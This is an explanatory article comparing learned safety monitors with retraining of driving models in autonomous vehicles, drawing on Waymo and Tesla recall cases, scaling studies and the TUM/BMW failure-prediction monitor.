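# Learned safety monitors and better driving models in autonomous vehicles: what each can and cannot detect

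## How a self-driving system fails and how a failure can be noticed

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, sensors and software do some or all of the driving. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades these systems from Level 0 to Level 5. The level matters for failures mainly because it determines who is there to catch a mistake. At Level 2, a driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, as Kuhn explains in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), the driver may look away but must be able to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human driver in the places and conditions its developer designed it for.

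Systems at all these levels sometimes fail, and developers commonly store large amounts of data from the cars. They can add the recording of a failure to the driving software's training data, so that the failure does not happen again, or use it to help train a learned monitor. This separate program estimates during a drive whether the driving software is about to fail and, if so, warns a driver or slows the car.

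### From sensors to steering

Traditional self-driving software is a series of modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes in order. As a car on a freeway approaches a lane closed with cones, its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) collect raw data. Localisation compares the data with a map to work out where the car is. Perception turns the data into objects with positions and speeds, such as a line of cones, a sign and a truck in the next lane. Prediction forecasts where the truck will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path, perhaps to slow down and merge behind the truck, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

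Each module relies largely on the output of the one before it. If perception takes the cones for scattered debris, prediction and planning can both work correctly and the car may still end up between the cones. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Information can also be lost without any module making an error. Kapse points out that an object detector typically passes on a box and a label and drops the rest of the scene. A dozen boxes labelled "cone" do not by themselves show that the lane is closed.

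An end-to-end system replaces the row of modules with one network that takes in sensor data and puts out steering and acceleration. Developers train the whole network together, using the error in the final output to adjust every layer. They don't have to decide beforehand which categories the software needs, so the network might learn how people drive around cones without ever having a label for them. However, its failures are harder to trace. When the car drives into the closed lane, there may be no list of detected objects to show whether it missed the cones or detected them and misjudged them. In practice, the two designs overlap. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats "end-to-end" as an overloaded term, since many such systems keep a good deal of internal structure and are end-to-end only in that their parts are trained together to improve the final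 plan. In either design, the driving model is the learned software that drives the car.

The driving model can make an error without the car failing. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts missing a pedestrian with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which may not change how the car drives. Kuhn accordingly separates component failures from system failures, in which the car as a whole no longer drives safely.

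It is hard to determine exactly when a self-driving system begins to fail. A crash shows that it has failed, but the car was probably driving unsafely for a while before that. Developers therefore often identify failures by disengagements, the moments when automated driving ends because a human takes over or the system hands back control. This label is convenient but imprecise, because a nervous test driver may take over when nothing was about to happen. Silent failures, in which the car does something unsafe and no person or system records it as a failure, are a worse problem for anyone who wants to learn from the records.

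### Two meanings of "detect"

The closed lane is a real case. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in six events in Phoenix in April. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had some mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the committee restricted freeway driving again. Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, and by 29 June all of its cars capable of driverless operation had new software.

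This is one kind of detection, in which people review records, see that several events belong to the same type, and change the software. It took weeks here, but it can be worthwhile even at that pace. Unlike anything in the car, the reviewers know how the drive ended and can replay it as often as they like. Ferreira and colleagues mention that labels for stored frames can come from human annotators, other sensors or other machine learning models, none of which has to work in real time.

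In the other sense, detecting a failure means flagging it on the road while there is still time to act. For the cars in the Bay Area, the alarm would have had to come from sensor data alone, before they reached the cones. An alarm raised once they were between the cones could at best have shortened the episode.

A developer can retrain a driving model on failures found afterward, but a monitor has to detect failures as they happen. A learned monitor requires both kinds of detection, because someone must first find and label the failures it learns from. People often confuse the two when they make claims about what a company "can detect". For example, a developer may have a thorough catalogue of past construction-zone failures but no way to notice the next one as it begins.

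### Four kinds of failure

Whether anything could have noticed a failure in time depends on what went wrong, and whether past data would have helped depends on what is already on record. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the second point with traffic signs. A car built for Europe that meets a Chinese sign is outside the conditions its developers planned for, and they will have almost no record of that sign. A rare European sign may appear in a handful of training images, too few for the model to learn it. In other cases there are enough images, but the model fails to learn the sign because of how its developers set up the training. More data would help with the rare sign, but would help less with a sign the model failed to learn despite having enough images.

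The simplest kind of failure is degraded sensor input. Raindrops on a lens, sun glare or fog can leave an image that, in Kuhn's view, no model could read correctly, however well trained. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-supervised system that relies on cameras, includes a function that is supposed to detect such conditions and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation into failures of that function in October 2024 and later upgraded it, with a summary that lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* puts the number of cars now under investigation at about 3.2 million. Presumably, similar failures are usually on record, since glare and fog recur every year, but the record is useful only if someone has linked the crash to the visibility.

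The driving model can misread a scene even when the images are clear, and it may be uncertain when it does. Kuhn's example is a bicycle on the roof of a car. A model that has learned cars and bicycles separately may split its scores between the two, and a monitor can detect that split. A large fleet has probably recorded images of such cars, though perhaps not many. Kuhn expects that adding them to the training set would reduce the uncertainty.

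When a model misreads a scene with high confidence, its score gives no sign of the error. Many classifiers end with a softmax, a step that rescales the raw scores for all categories so that they add up to one. The results look like probabilities, but Ferreira and colleagues stress that they are only normalised scores and are often too high. Kuhn notes that training also pushes the model towards extreme scores, because the usual training objective is at its best when the correct category gets a score of exactly one. An attacker can cause a confident misreading deliberately by painting black lines on a road that the model takes for lane markings. A dog on the road could cause one by accident. A model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of images from German cities, has no category for dogs, so any label it gives the dog is wrong, whatever the score.

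Developers probably have few recorded examples of confident misreadings, even if such misreadings are common. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a training stage in which developers look for cases where the model is uncertain or departs from what a skilled human would do. Searching for uncertainty will miss a confident misreading, so developers will collect it only if a human in the car did something different or the drive ended badly enough for someone to review it.

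Finally, the driving model can read the scene correctly and take the wrong action. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with its lights flashing and then moved off too early. A monitor that checks only perception would have detected little wrong in either case. Examples of the school bus failure can accumulate quickly because buses stop on the same streets every school day, whereas the flood recall describes a single event. Waymo responded to the flood on the same day by restricting when and where its cars drive, which requires no training data.

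The construction-zone failures may involve more than one kind of failure. Waymo said the cause was failing to recognise the zone "and/or" wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards. The first is a misreading, though Waymo did not state how confident the system was, and the second is a wrong action. It is also debatable whether the May failures were already on record. The Phoenix events were known by then and also ended with cars in closed freeway lanes, but the Phoenix cars had passed ramp signs, while the cars in May drove between cones. A person would call the two similar, but only a test can show whether a learned model handles them similarly.

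### Alarms, fallbacks and how to score them

How much an alarm helps depends on the fallback it triggers. The fallback may be a warning to the driver, a handover, slowing down or a controlled stop, and each is unsuitable in some situations. Ferreira and colleagues note that a handover can be hazardous when the car needs to react fast, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. They also want a monitor to keep the system available, since a car that stops at every doubt avoids most accidents but is useless for transport.

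How well a fallback works depends heavily on lead time, the time between the alarm and the failure. Kuhn cites a simulator study in which drivers who had not been watching the road took up to 40 seconds to regain full control. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 1,100 metres in that time. Kuhn's own monitor, trained on disengagements from BMW test drives, predicts failures at most seven seconds ahead, or just under 200 metres at the same speed. That may be enough for the car to slow down or for an attentive driver to take over. NHTSA's current questions to Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), are partly about whether the system alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

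To score a monitor, a developer runs it over recorded driving and compares its alarms with what happened next. Suppose the recording consists of 1,000 short windows, of which 100 ended in a failure and 900 were uneventful, with these illustrative results:

| | Failure followed | Nothing happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 45 |
| No alarm | 20 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The detection rate (also called the true positive rate or recall) is the share of actual failures that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of uneventful windows that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. On real roads, failures are far rarer than one window in ten, so a monitor with these same rates would raise many more false alarms for each failure it caught.

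A monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate both depend on a threshold. Most monitors produce a score for each window, and the developer decides how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. For driving, both rates should also be reported with a lead time, because a monitor can score well with alarms that come half a second before a crash, which leaves little time to act.

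Researchers who want to compare monitors without choosing a threshold often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It has a simpler reading as a probability:

AUROC = P(score of a random failure > score of a random success), with ties counting half.

If three failures have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three successes have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of a failure and a success. The failure has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A monitor that guesses would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1. AUROC is useful for ranking methods, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use in a car, including those that set off an alarm in every second window. A detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate is therefore worth looking for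 as well. Ferreira and colleagues list one common version, the detection rate at the threshold where the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs, which is the 80% in the table.

### Retraining, monitoring or both

Retraining is meant to remove a failure from the driving model. If it works, the car drives past the cones without an alarm or a fallback, but only after the developer has found the failure, retrained the model, tested it and released it. Monitoring leaves the driving model unchanged and is meant to limit the damage when it fails. Kuhn assumes that any system will make mistakes in practice, however well its developers design it, and observes that most related research tries to improve the model instead. Nebot and Berrio Perez put more emphasis on the improvement cycle, in which corrections by human drivers across a fleet become training material for the next version.

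A developer can use both a safety monitor and a better driving model. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the frames a monitor flags can be used in later retraining. Waymo's remedy for the construction zones also has elements of both. The new software is better at recognising the zones and gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and it also slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also made operational changes that allow more remote assistance for cars that still enter a zone.

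## The case for improving the driving model

The main argument for improving the driving model is that a successful repair removes the cause of a failure, so the car needs no alarm or fallback for it. The repair also reaches every car that gets the release, so a fix for closed lanes, for example, covers cars that have never encountered one.

Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 closed lanes in a month and drives into 20 of them. A monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 16 of the 20 failures and raise about 49 false alarms at the other 980 lanes. A retrained model that avoids 16 of the 20 would also leave four failures, but it would trigger no fallbacks.

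Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out this view in detail. The company derives three systems from one large model: a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic, which evaluates recorded driving. In an inner training loop, the Driver learns through reinforcement learning, trying out actions in simulation and receiving rewards or penalties for them. In an outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving on real trips, Waymo generates better behaviour for the same events and trains the Driver on it, and the Simulator and Critic check the result before release. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers but now has far more driverless miles, and it claims "there is simply no substitute for this volume of real-world fully autonomous experience". The claim is plausible, since only a driverless car records what its software does when nobody intervenes, but Waymo is describing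 its own product. Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo published the description after deadly incidents involving pets.

In an October 2025 post, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, defended the company's choice to train its driving system as a single network. He objects to separate modules because they make the system cumbersome and limit what it can do, according to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as writing that in a single network "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Training uses these gradients to correct the network's weights. Because they reach every layer, engineers don't have to work out which module was at fault.

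Elluswamy's examples are judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He thinks that by training on human driving, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value". This helps with failures in which the car sees the scene correctly but takes the wrong action. However, people also tailgate and roll through stop signs, so the developer still has to choose which driving to copy.

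### From a recorded failure to a new release

Once the developer has recordings of failures, it has to use them to train a better model. Each step of this retraining loop can go wrong.

The developer first groups the recordings so that engineers can work on types of failure rather than single events. Grouping by appearance is easy but can mislead, because similar videos may show failures with different causes. Two cars may both enter closed lanes, one because it missed the cones and the other because it gave more weight to a truck behind it. Training on more pictures of cones would help only the first. Automatic review can also miss failures if the reviewing model makes the same errors as the driving model. Waymo considers it a strength that its Critic and Driver come from the same underlying model, but the Critic may therefore fail to flag a scene that the Driver misreads.

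Recordings of failures also need corrected labels, because a model that learns by imitation would otherwise treat the recorded path as correct. This is why Waymo generates alternative behaviour for flagged events. Errors are hard to avoid when software does the labelling. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) labelled turns and lane changes automatically from map data. They accepted a small share of wrong labels because their checks suggested little effect on the overall results. That is reasonable for more than 8,000 hours of driving, but in a repair set of 50 clips, just five wrong labels would make up a tenth of the set.

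Fifty clips are rarely enough, so the developer adds similar scenes from the archive or a simulator. Ordinary recordings contain little besides routine driving. In the data that Naumann and colleagues used, the car was keeping its lane 91.8% of the time, turning 5.2% and changing lanes 3%. Waymo can use a text prompt to change the weather or time of day in a real scene, which produces artificial camera and lidar data. The model may learn one style of cone and miss others if the added scenes are too alike, and it may detect closures where there are none if too many scenes are added.

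Retraining a network to improve one skill can damage another. The network stores its skills in shared weights, so an update that improves its driving around cones also changes how it drives elsewhere. In the extreme case, a network that trains only on new examples loses much of what it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually mix in old data to prevent this, but some goals of driving conflict with each other. A model that learns to slow down for every cone will probably enter fewer closed lanes but obstruct more traffic.

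Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the conflict between avoiding collisions and making progress when it compares planners of different sizes. It counts a simulated drive as a failure if the car causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did. The researchers also tuned each model to be about equally assertive before comparing them. Otherwise, a model could have avoided collisions simply by driving timidly.

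Regression tests are supposed to catch such damage before release. The developer runs the new model through old scenes and looks for any that the previous model handled and the new one fails. Tesla's simulator can replay past failures and add events such as a vehicle cutting in, according to Tesla commentator Merritt's unofficial summary of a company talk. The total number of failures can fall even when the model gets worse at one kind of scene. For example, a new release might fail 5 of 100 closed-lane scenes where the old one failed 40, but fail 25 of 2,000 merging scenes where the old one failed 10. Total failures would fall by 20, even though the new release would be two and a half times as likely to fail in a merging scene.

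Small test sets are another problem. A model that fails 1% of the time in some type of scene has about a 5% chance of passing 300 such scenes in a row, so passing all 300 can't rule out a 1% failure rate. That rate would be alarming for a type of scene that a fleet encounters thousands of times a day.

At the end of the loop, Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) has a steering committee and a safety board decide whether the model is ready by checking that the remaining risk stays within targets set beforehand. A careful developer then releases the software to a few cars. This can expose frequent problems, but crashes are too rare for it to test crash risk well. Waymo's public safety data show about 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles. At that rate, one would expect three or four injury crashes over five million miles. If a new release doubled the rate, one would expect six or seven,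 but chance alone could produce that difference. The developer therefore has to watch for more common signs of trouble, such as hard braking, and hope that they track crash risk.

### Whether more data and computing power help

A repair fixes one type of failure, while a larger training run might improve driving in general. Researchers measure such gains in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model predicts a path from a recording of a human driving, and the error is the distance between this path and the one the human drove. The recording stays the same whatever the model predicts. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, and each action changes what it sees next. Closed-loop tests better reflect driving on the road, but open-loop tests are cheaper to run and much easier to repeat.

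Baniodeh and colleagues studied both using data from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, about 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (adjustable weights). Each model received five seconds of history and predicted the movements of up to eight road users over the next eleven seconds. The inputs were lists of objects, road lines and traffic lights, so the study tests prediction and planning but not perception.

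The prediction error fell steadily as the researchers spent more computation. A power law with a constant fitted the results well:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here L is the error, C is the amount of computation used in training, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant L∞ is the error that would remain no matter how much computation training used. Part of it may arise because other people on the road are unpredictable. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that it mainly reflects the limits of their study, such as overlapping training examples and a basic set of inputs. If so, better data could lower it.

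They also calculated that with ten times the computation, the best model has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. This suits a company with a fleet, because small models run fast enough for a car and the fleet supplies the data.

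For the closed-loop test, the researchers adapted the models to follow a route and had them drive in simulated traffic for 30 seconds at a time. The models failed less often as training computation rose, in a pattern similar to that of the open-loop error. This is probably the best published evidence that scale makes a planner drive better and that open-loop error can guide development. However, the evidence comes from Waymo and covers only driving in its own simulator, and its definition of failure includes being slower than a human. The researchers also caution that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

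Naumann and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, got a less encouraging result. Their network turned camera images directly into a three-second path, and they trained it on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Open-loop error kept falling, though slowly towards the end. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error at the end of the path from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or less than 3%. From the trend, they estimated how much more driving each further gain would take:

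| Reduction in final error | Additional driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the same method predicted 4,793 hours for a result that took 8,192. A larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best result.

In closed-loop tests on two simulated highways with little traffic, however, extra data stopped helping early. The average distance before the car left the drivable area rose until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at around one kilometre. A bigger planning component did not change this. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift, which means that the model ends up in situations missing from its training data. Human drivers rarely drift half a metre towards the edge of the lane, so the recordings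 contain few examples of how to recover. After one small error, the model is therefore in a situation that its training data barely covers, and it makes larger errors.

The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier work found a weak link between the two kinds of test because it compared models of different designs. That can't explain NVIDIA's plateau, which appeared when only the amount of data changed. Two other differences seem more important. Waymo's planner received objects in the same form in training and in simulation, while NVIDIA's was trained on real images and tested on computer-generated ones. Waymo's planner also generated 128 possible futures at every step and chose a typical one, whereas NVIDIA's produced a single path. The plateau remained when NVIDIA's researchers altered the training images to reduce the visual difference between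 real and simulated images, so the images are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

One remedy for covariate shift is to let the model make its mistakes during training. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes a simulator, built from real driving data, in which the model trains on the results of its own actions. Waymo's inner loop has the same purpose. If this works, the limit NVIDIA found may apply more to imitating recorded drives than to learned driving in general.

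*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what driving models learn as they improve. The researchers trained one type of model to imitate recorded drivers and another by reinforcement learning, using increasing amounts of Waymo's public data. Both types drove better in simulation with more data, but the imitation model's improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal signals where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later.

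With more data, the models got better at ignoring distant vehicles. But the signal for the other vehicle in a collision became clear only about a second before impact. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time, which is too little to avoid most crashes. The reinforcement learning model seemed to have the same weakness, but it crashed so rarely that there were few cases to examine. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, so the models may have encoded the danger somewhat earlier.

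The same study gives a reason to repair the model. When Jeon and colleagues edited the internal signal for another vehicle, the car's own plan often changed to match, in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model and 37 of 58 for the other. In most of these cases, the edit introduced an artificial conflict to test whether the plan would adapt. In the few where it corrected a real misprediction, the plan often improved. Better prediction of other vehicles would therefore probably improve driving, but more data of the usual kind may not be enough to achieve this.

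### Crash rates of a driverless fleet

Simulated failures matter only as a guide to real ones. The latest comparison for a driverless fleet comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It sets Waymo's crashes against those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
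| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These are large differences, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The second row is based on only about three serious crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 58. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The human injury figure includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police, based on a national estimate that may not fit every city.

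The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it excludes the closed freeway lanes that led to Waymo's recall in June 2026. Driving between cones without injuring anyone would not count as an injury crash on any road, so a fleet can have an excellent crash record and still repeat a dangerous mistake.

An outside study supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge which crashes those were, and counted 64 for Waymo. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The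 study depends on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can calculate the same rate for them.

The two comparisons support the claim that a system built around a steadily improving driving model can be much safer than human drivers on city streets. They can't show how much of that safety came from retraining, because the results reflect everything that keeps the cars safe, including remote assistance and a separate onboard check of planned paths. They also can't show whether the latest software release is better than the one before, because Waymo pools crashes from many releases.

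### How a driving model can signal its own doubt

Supporters of improving the driving model might add that a good model can also indicate when it may be wrong, which would make a separate monitor unnecessary. The indicator that takes the least extra work is the confidence score that many models already produce. If a model gives a score of 0.6 that a lane is closed, the car can slow down and wait for a better view. Developers can check these scores against recordings, where the lane should be closed in about 60% of the scenes that scored 0.6.

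A single score doesn't show why the model is unsure. Two techniques from the 2010s are meant to recover this information by collecting several predictions for the same input. One is the ensemble, in which the developer trains several networks separately, each from a different random starting point, and compares their outputs. The networks tend to agree when the training data determine the answer and often differ when they don't.

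Dropout sampling gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on and process the same image 20 times, they get 20 slightly different predictions, and the spread indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

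Take an ensemble of five networks that estimate the probability that the lane ahead is closed. The numbers here are illustrative:

| Scene | Five estimates | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones half hidden by spray | 0.58, 0.62, 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar type of barrier | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.15, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Closed lane that all five misread | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

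The first two scenes have the same average but call for different responses. In the spray, all five networks give intermediate probabilities because the view is poor, so more training would help little. With the unfamiliar barrier, each network gives a probability fairly close to 0 or 1, but the networks disagree, which suggests that the training data contain too few such barriers. A car that slows down whenever the average lies between 0.2 and 0.8 or the standard deviation exceeds 0.1 would slow down in both scenes. In the third scene, it would drive into the closed lane without warning.

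The third case happens because the five networks usually share their training data, labels and design. If the training set contains no lanes closed in this particular way, or if annotators labelled such lanes as open, every network can learn the same wrong answer. Dropout sampling has even less variety, since all of its answers come from one set of weights. Checking the scores against recordings doesn't solve the problem either, because a model's scores can be accurate on average over a million ordinary scenes and badly wrong in a rare type of scene that hardly affects the average.

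A planner's output can also indicate uncertainty about actions. Baniodeh and colleagues draw 128 futures at each step and use them only to choose a plan, but the spread of those futures could also show whether the model has one clear plan, in which case they would lie close together. However, scattered futures may only mean that there are two good ways around an obstacle. The futures can also agree on a mistake, because a planner that has wrongly learned to keep going through floodwater could produce 128 futures that all continue into the water.

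These methods also take time and computing power, which are scarce in a car. Waymo already has to compress its large models into smaller ones to run them on board, and an ensemble of five would multiply the computation. The extra computation may be worthwhile for scenes in which the model is unsure. But when the model is confidently wrong, adding more networks of the same kind may still not raise an alarm.

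## The case for a separate monitor trained on recorded failures

A separate monitor doesn't have to rely on the driving model's estimate of its own uncertainty. In 2021, Eckehard Steinbach, a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), described a monitor his group had developed with BMW. "We completely ignore what the car thinks," he said in TUM's *New early warning system for self-driving cars*. The monitor looks for patterns in what happened shortly before automated driving ended on BMW's test drives. If a similar pattern appears on a later drive, it warns the driver.

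The main argument for the monitor, made by Kuhn, who developed it for his doctorate, is that training on many recorded failures could teach it to recognise scenes in which the driving model is confident and wrong. For example, the model might put the chance that a lane is closed at 2%, and a safety driver might then take over just before the cones. The model's score would not indicate a problem, but the recording would still be labelled a failure.

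Kuhn also claims that any critical uncertainty the model's own estimates miss will result in a recorded failure. This is too optimistic, because a silent failure goes into the archive as successful driving, and a monitor trained on it learns that the scene is safe.

A black-box monitor of this kind also has practical advantages. It works with driving software whose internals are secret, and its labels cost almost nothing because test cars already carry safety drivers. In TUM's announcement, Kuhn calls each critical situation on a test drive "a new training example". Zhang, Huang and colleagues add in *D2MON* (2022) that changing the driving software takes a lot of work and can introduce new bugs, whereas a separate monitor leaves the software as it is.

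*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) claims that predicting a failure is easier than making the correct driving decision. This is plausible. At a flooded road, for example, a monitor only has to recognise that drives through such scenes tend to go badly, while the driving model has to judge the depth of the water and find another way round.

### How the monitor learned from BMW's test drives

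*Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version of the Munich monitor, which used data from three months of drives. It used the car's motion and the number of objects the car had detected to predict failures up to seven seconds ahead, with more than 80% accuracy. Kuhn's dissertation extends the data to six months of drives and adds camera images and planned paths.

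The cars were BMW prototypes driven on city streets and highways around Munich, in weather that included snow and fog, and they produced 2,549 usable disengagements. Kuhn took the last ten seconds before each one and added 2,549 randomly chosen ten-second clips of uneventful driving, for about 14 hours in total. He stopped at ten seconds because a car at 50 km/h covers almost 140 metres in that time, and any earlier the cause of the failure might still be too far away to matter.

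The safety driver's interventions matter more for the argument than the disengagements triggered by the car's own safety checks, because without the driver the car would have kept going. Kuhn trained the monitor on both, so some of its successes may be predictions that the car's own checks were about to trigger a disengagement. Kuhn suggests separating the two in future work.

The data contain ten measurements per second, so each ten-second clip has 100. The monitor processes three seconds at a time, in a window that moves forward by a tenth of a second, and each window gets the label of the whole clip. A window that ends seven seconds before a takeover therefore counts as a failure, even if the car is still driving well. With these labels, the monitor can learn early signs of trouble, if there are any.

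Kuhn trained a separate classifier for each of three inputs:

- **Car motion.** This consists of speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and the rate at which the car is turning. The classifier is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what came before. It is tiny, with about 20,000 adjustable weights.
- **Difference images.** Kuhn took four greyscale camera images, each a second apart, and subtracted each from the next. He stored the three results as the colour channels of a single picture. Parts of the scene that stay the same mostly disappear, while a car cutting in stands out, and the colour indicates when it moved. The classifier is ResNet50, an image-recognition network that had already trained on more than a million ordinary photographs. Kuhn retrained only its last ten layers, since a few thousand failures are too few to train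 all 50.
- **Planned paths.** Ten times a second, BMW's software plans 30 points for the car to reach over the next three seconds. A second, larger LSTM reads the latest 30 of these plans. If the software can't decide how to pass an obstacle, its plans may swing from left to right while the car is still driving straight. In one recorded failure, the software kept planning a move to the left with ever sharper turns, then planned to stop, and the driver took over.

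The third input doesn't quite fit Steinbach's description, since a planned path is close to what the car "thinks". But the monitor is still black-box, because the path is an output of the driving model. Some of the early recordings lacked planned paths, so Kuhn added a month of drives and compared all three inputs on a later set of 2,624 disengagements.

Each classifier produces a failure probability ten times a second. A bump in the road can disturb a single prediction, so Kuhn smooths the output by averaging the latest 30:

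smoothed P(t) = [P(t) + P(t − 1) + … + P(t − 29)] / 30

Here t counts the predictions. The smoothing removes outliers but delays the alarm. If the raw probability jumps from 0 to 1, the average passes 0.5 only after 16 predictions, or 1.6 seconds.

The last step is late fusion, in which the monitor combines the classifiers' separate predictions. Kuhn averages the three probabilities. If motion gives 0.35, images 0.80 and planned paths 0.62, the average is 0.59, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5. He also tried learning a separate weight for each input, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy. Because the classifiers are separate, a developer can see which input raised the alarm and add another input later without retraining the existing classifiers.

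### What the monitor detected and missed

Kuhn held back a tenth of the clips for testing, roughly 260 failures and 260 uneventful clips. Accuracy here is the share of correct predictions across both groups, so guessing would score 50%.

| Input | Accuracy | AUROC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car motion | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
| Difference images | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
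| Images and planned paths | 88.8% | 0.956 | 65.4 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

Images are clearly the best single input, and adding planned paths helps a good deal. Adding motion as well gains only 0.3 percentage points, equivalent to one or two test clips.

Seven seconds before the disengagement, the combined monitor still detected over 86% of failures with a false alarm rate below 15%. In the test set, that is about 225 of the 260 failures, with up to 39 false alarms. In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) report a higher false alarm rate, 20%, for the version that used only motion and images. However, half of the test clips ended in failure, a far larger share than on an ordinary drive.

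The figures are probably also a little too high, because Kuhn seems to have used the test clips to choose the window length. The motion classifier reached 78.2% with three-second windows, but only 70.1% with two seconds and 73.3% with four. There is no obvious reason why three seconds should be so much better than both, so part of the difference may be luck. With 260 failures, chance alone could move the detection rate by about four points either way.

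The alarm might also come later on a continuous drive than it did in the test. The test restarted the smoothing with each clip, so the prediction seven seconds ahead had no earlier predictions to average with. On a continuous drive, that prediction would be averaged with those from the previous three seconds, when any signs of trouble were presumably weaker.

The motion classifier had evidently learned to treat low speed as a sign of failure. In uneventful clips, the car was driving almost twice as fast when the classifier was right as when it raised a false alarm. In clips of failures, the car was driving more than 50% faster when the classifier missed the failure than when it detected it. The classifier would therefore be prone to false alarms when a car moves slowly down a quiet street, and more likely to miss failures at high speed, where a crash would do more harm.

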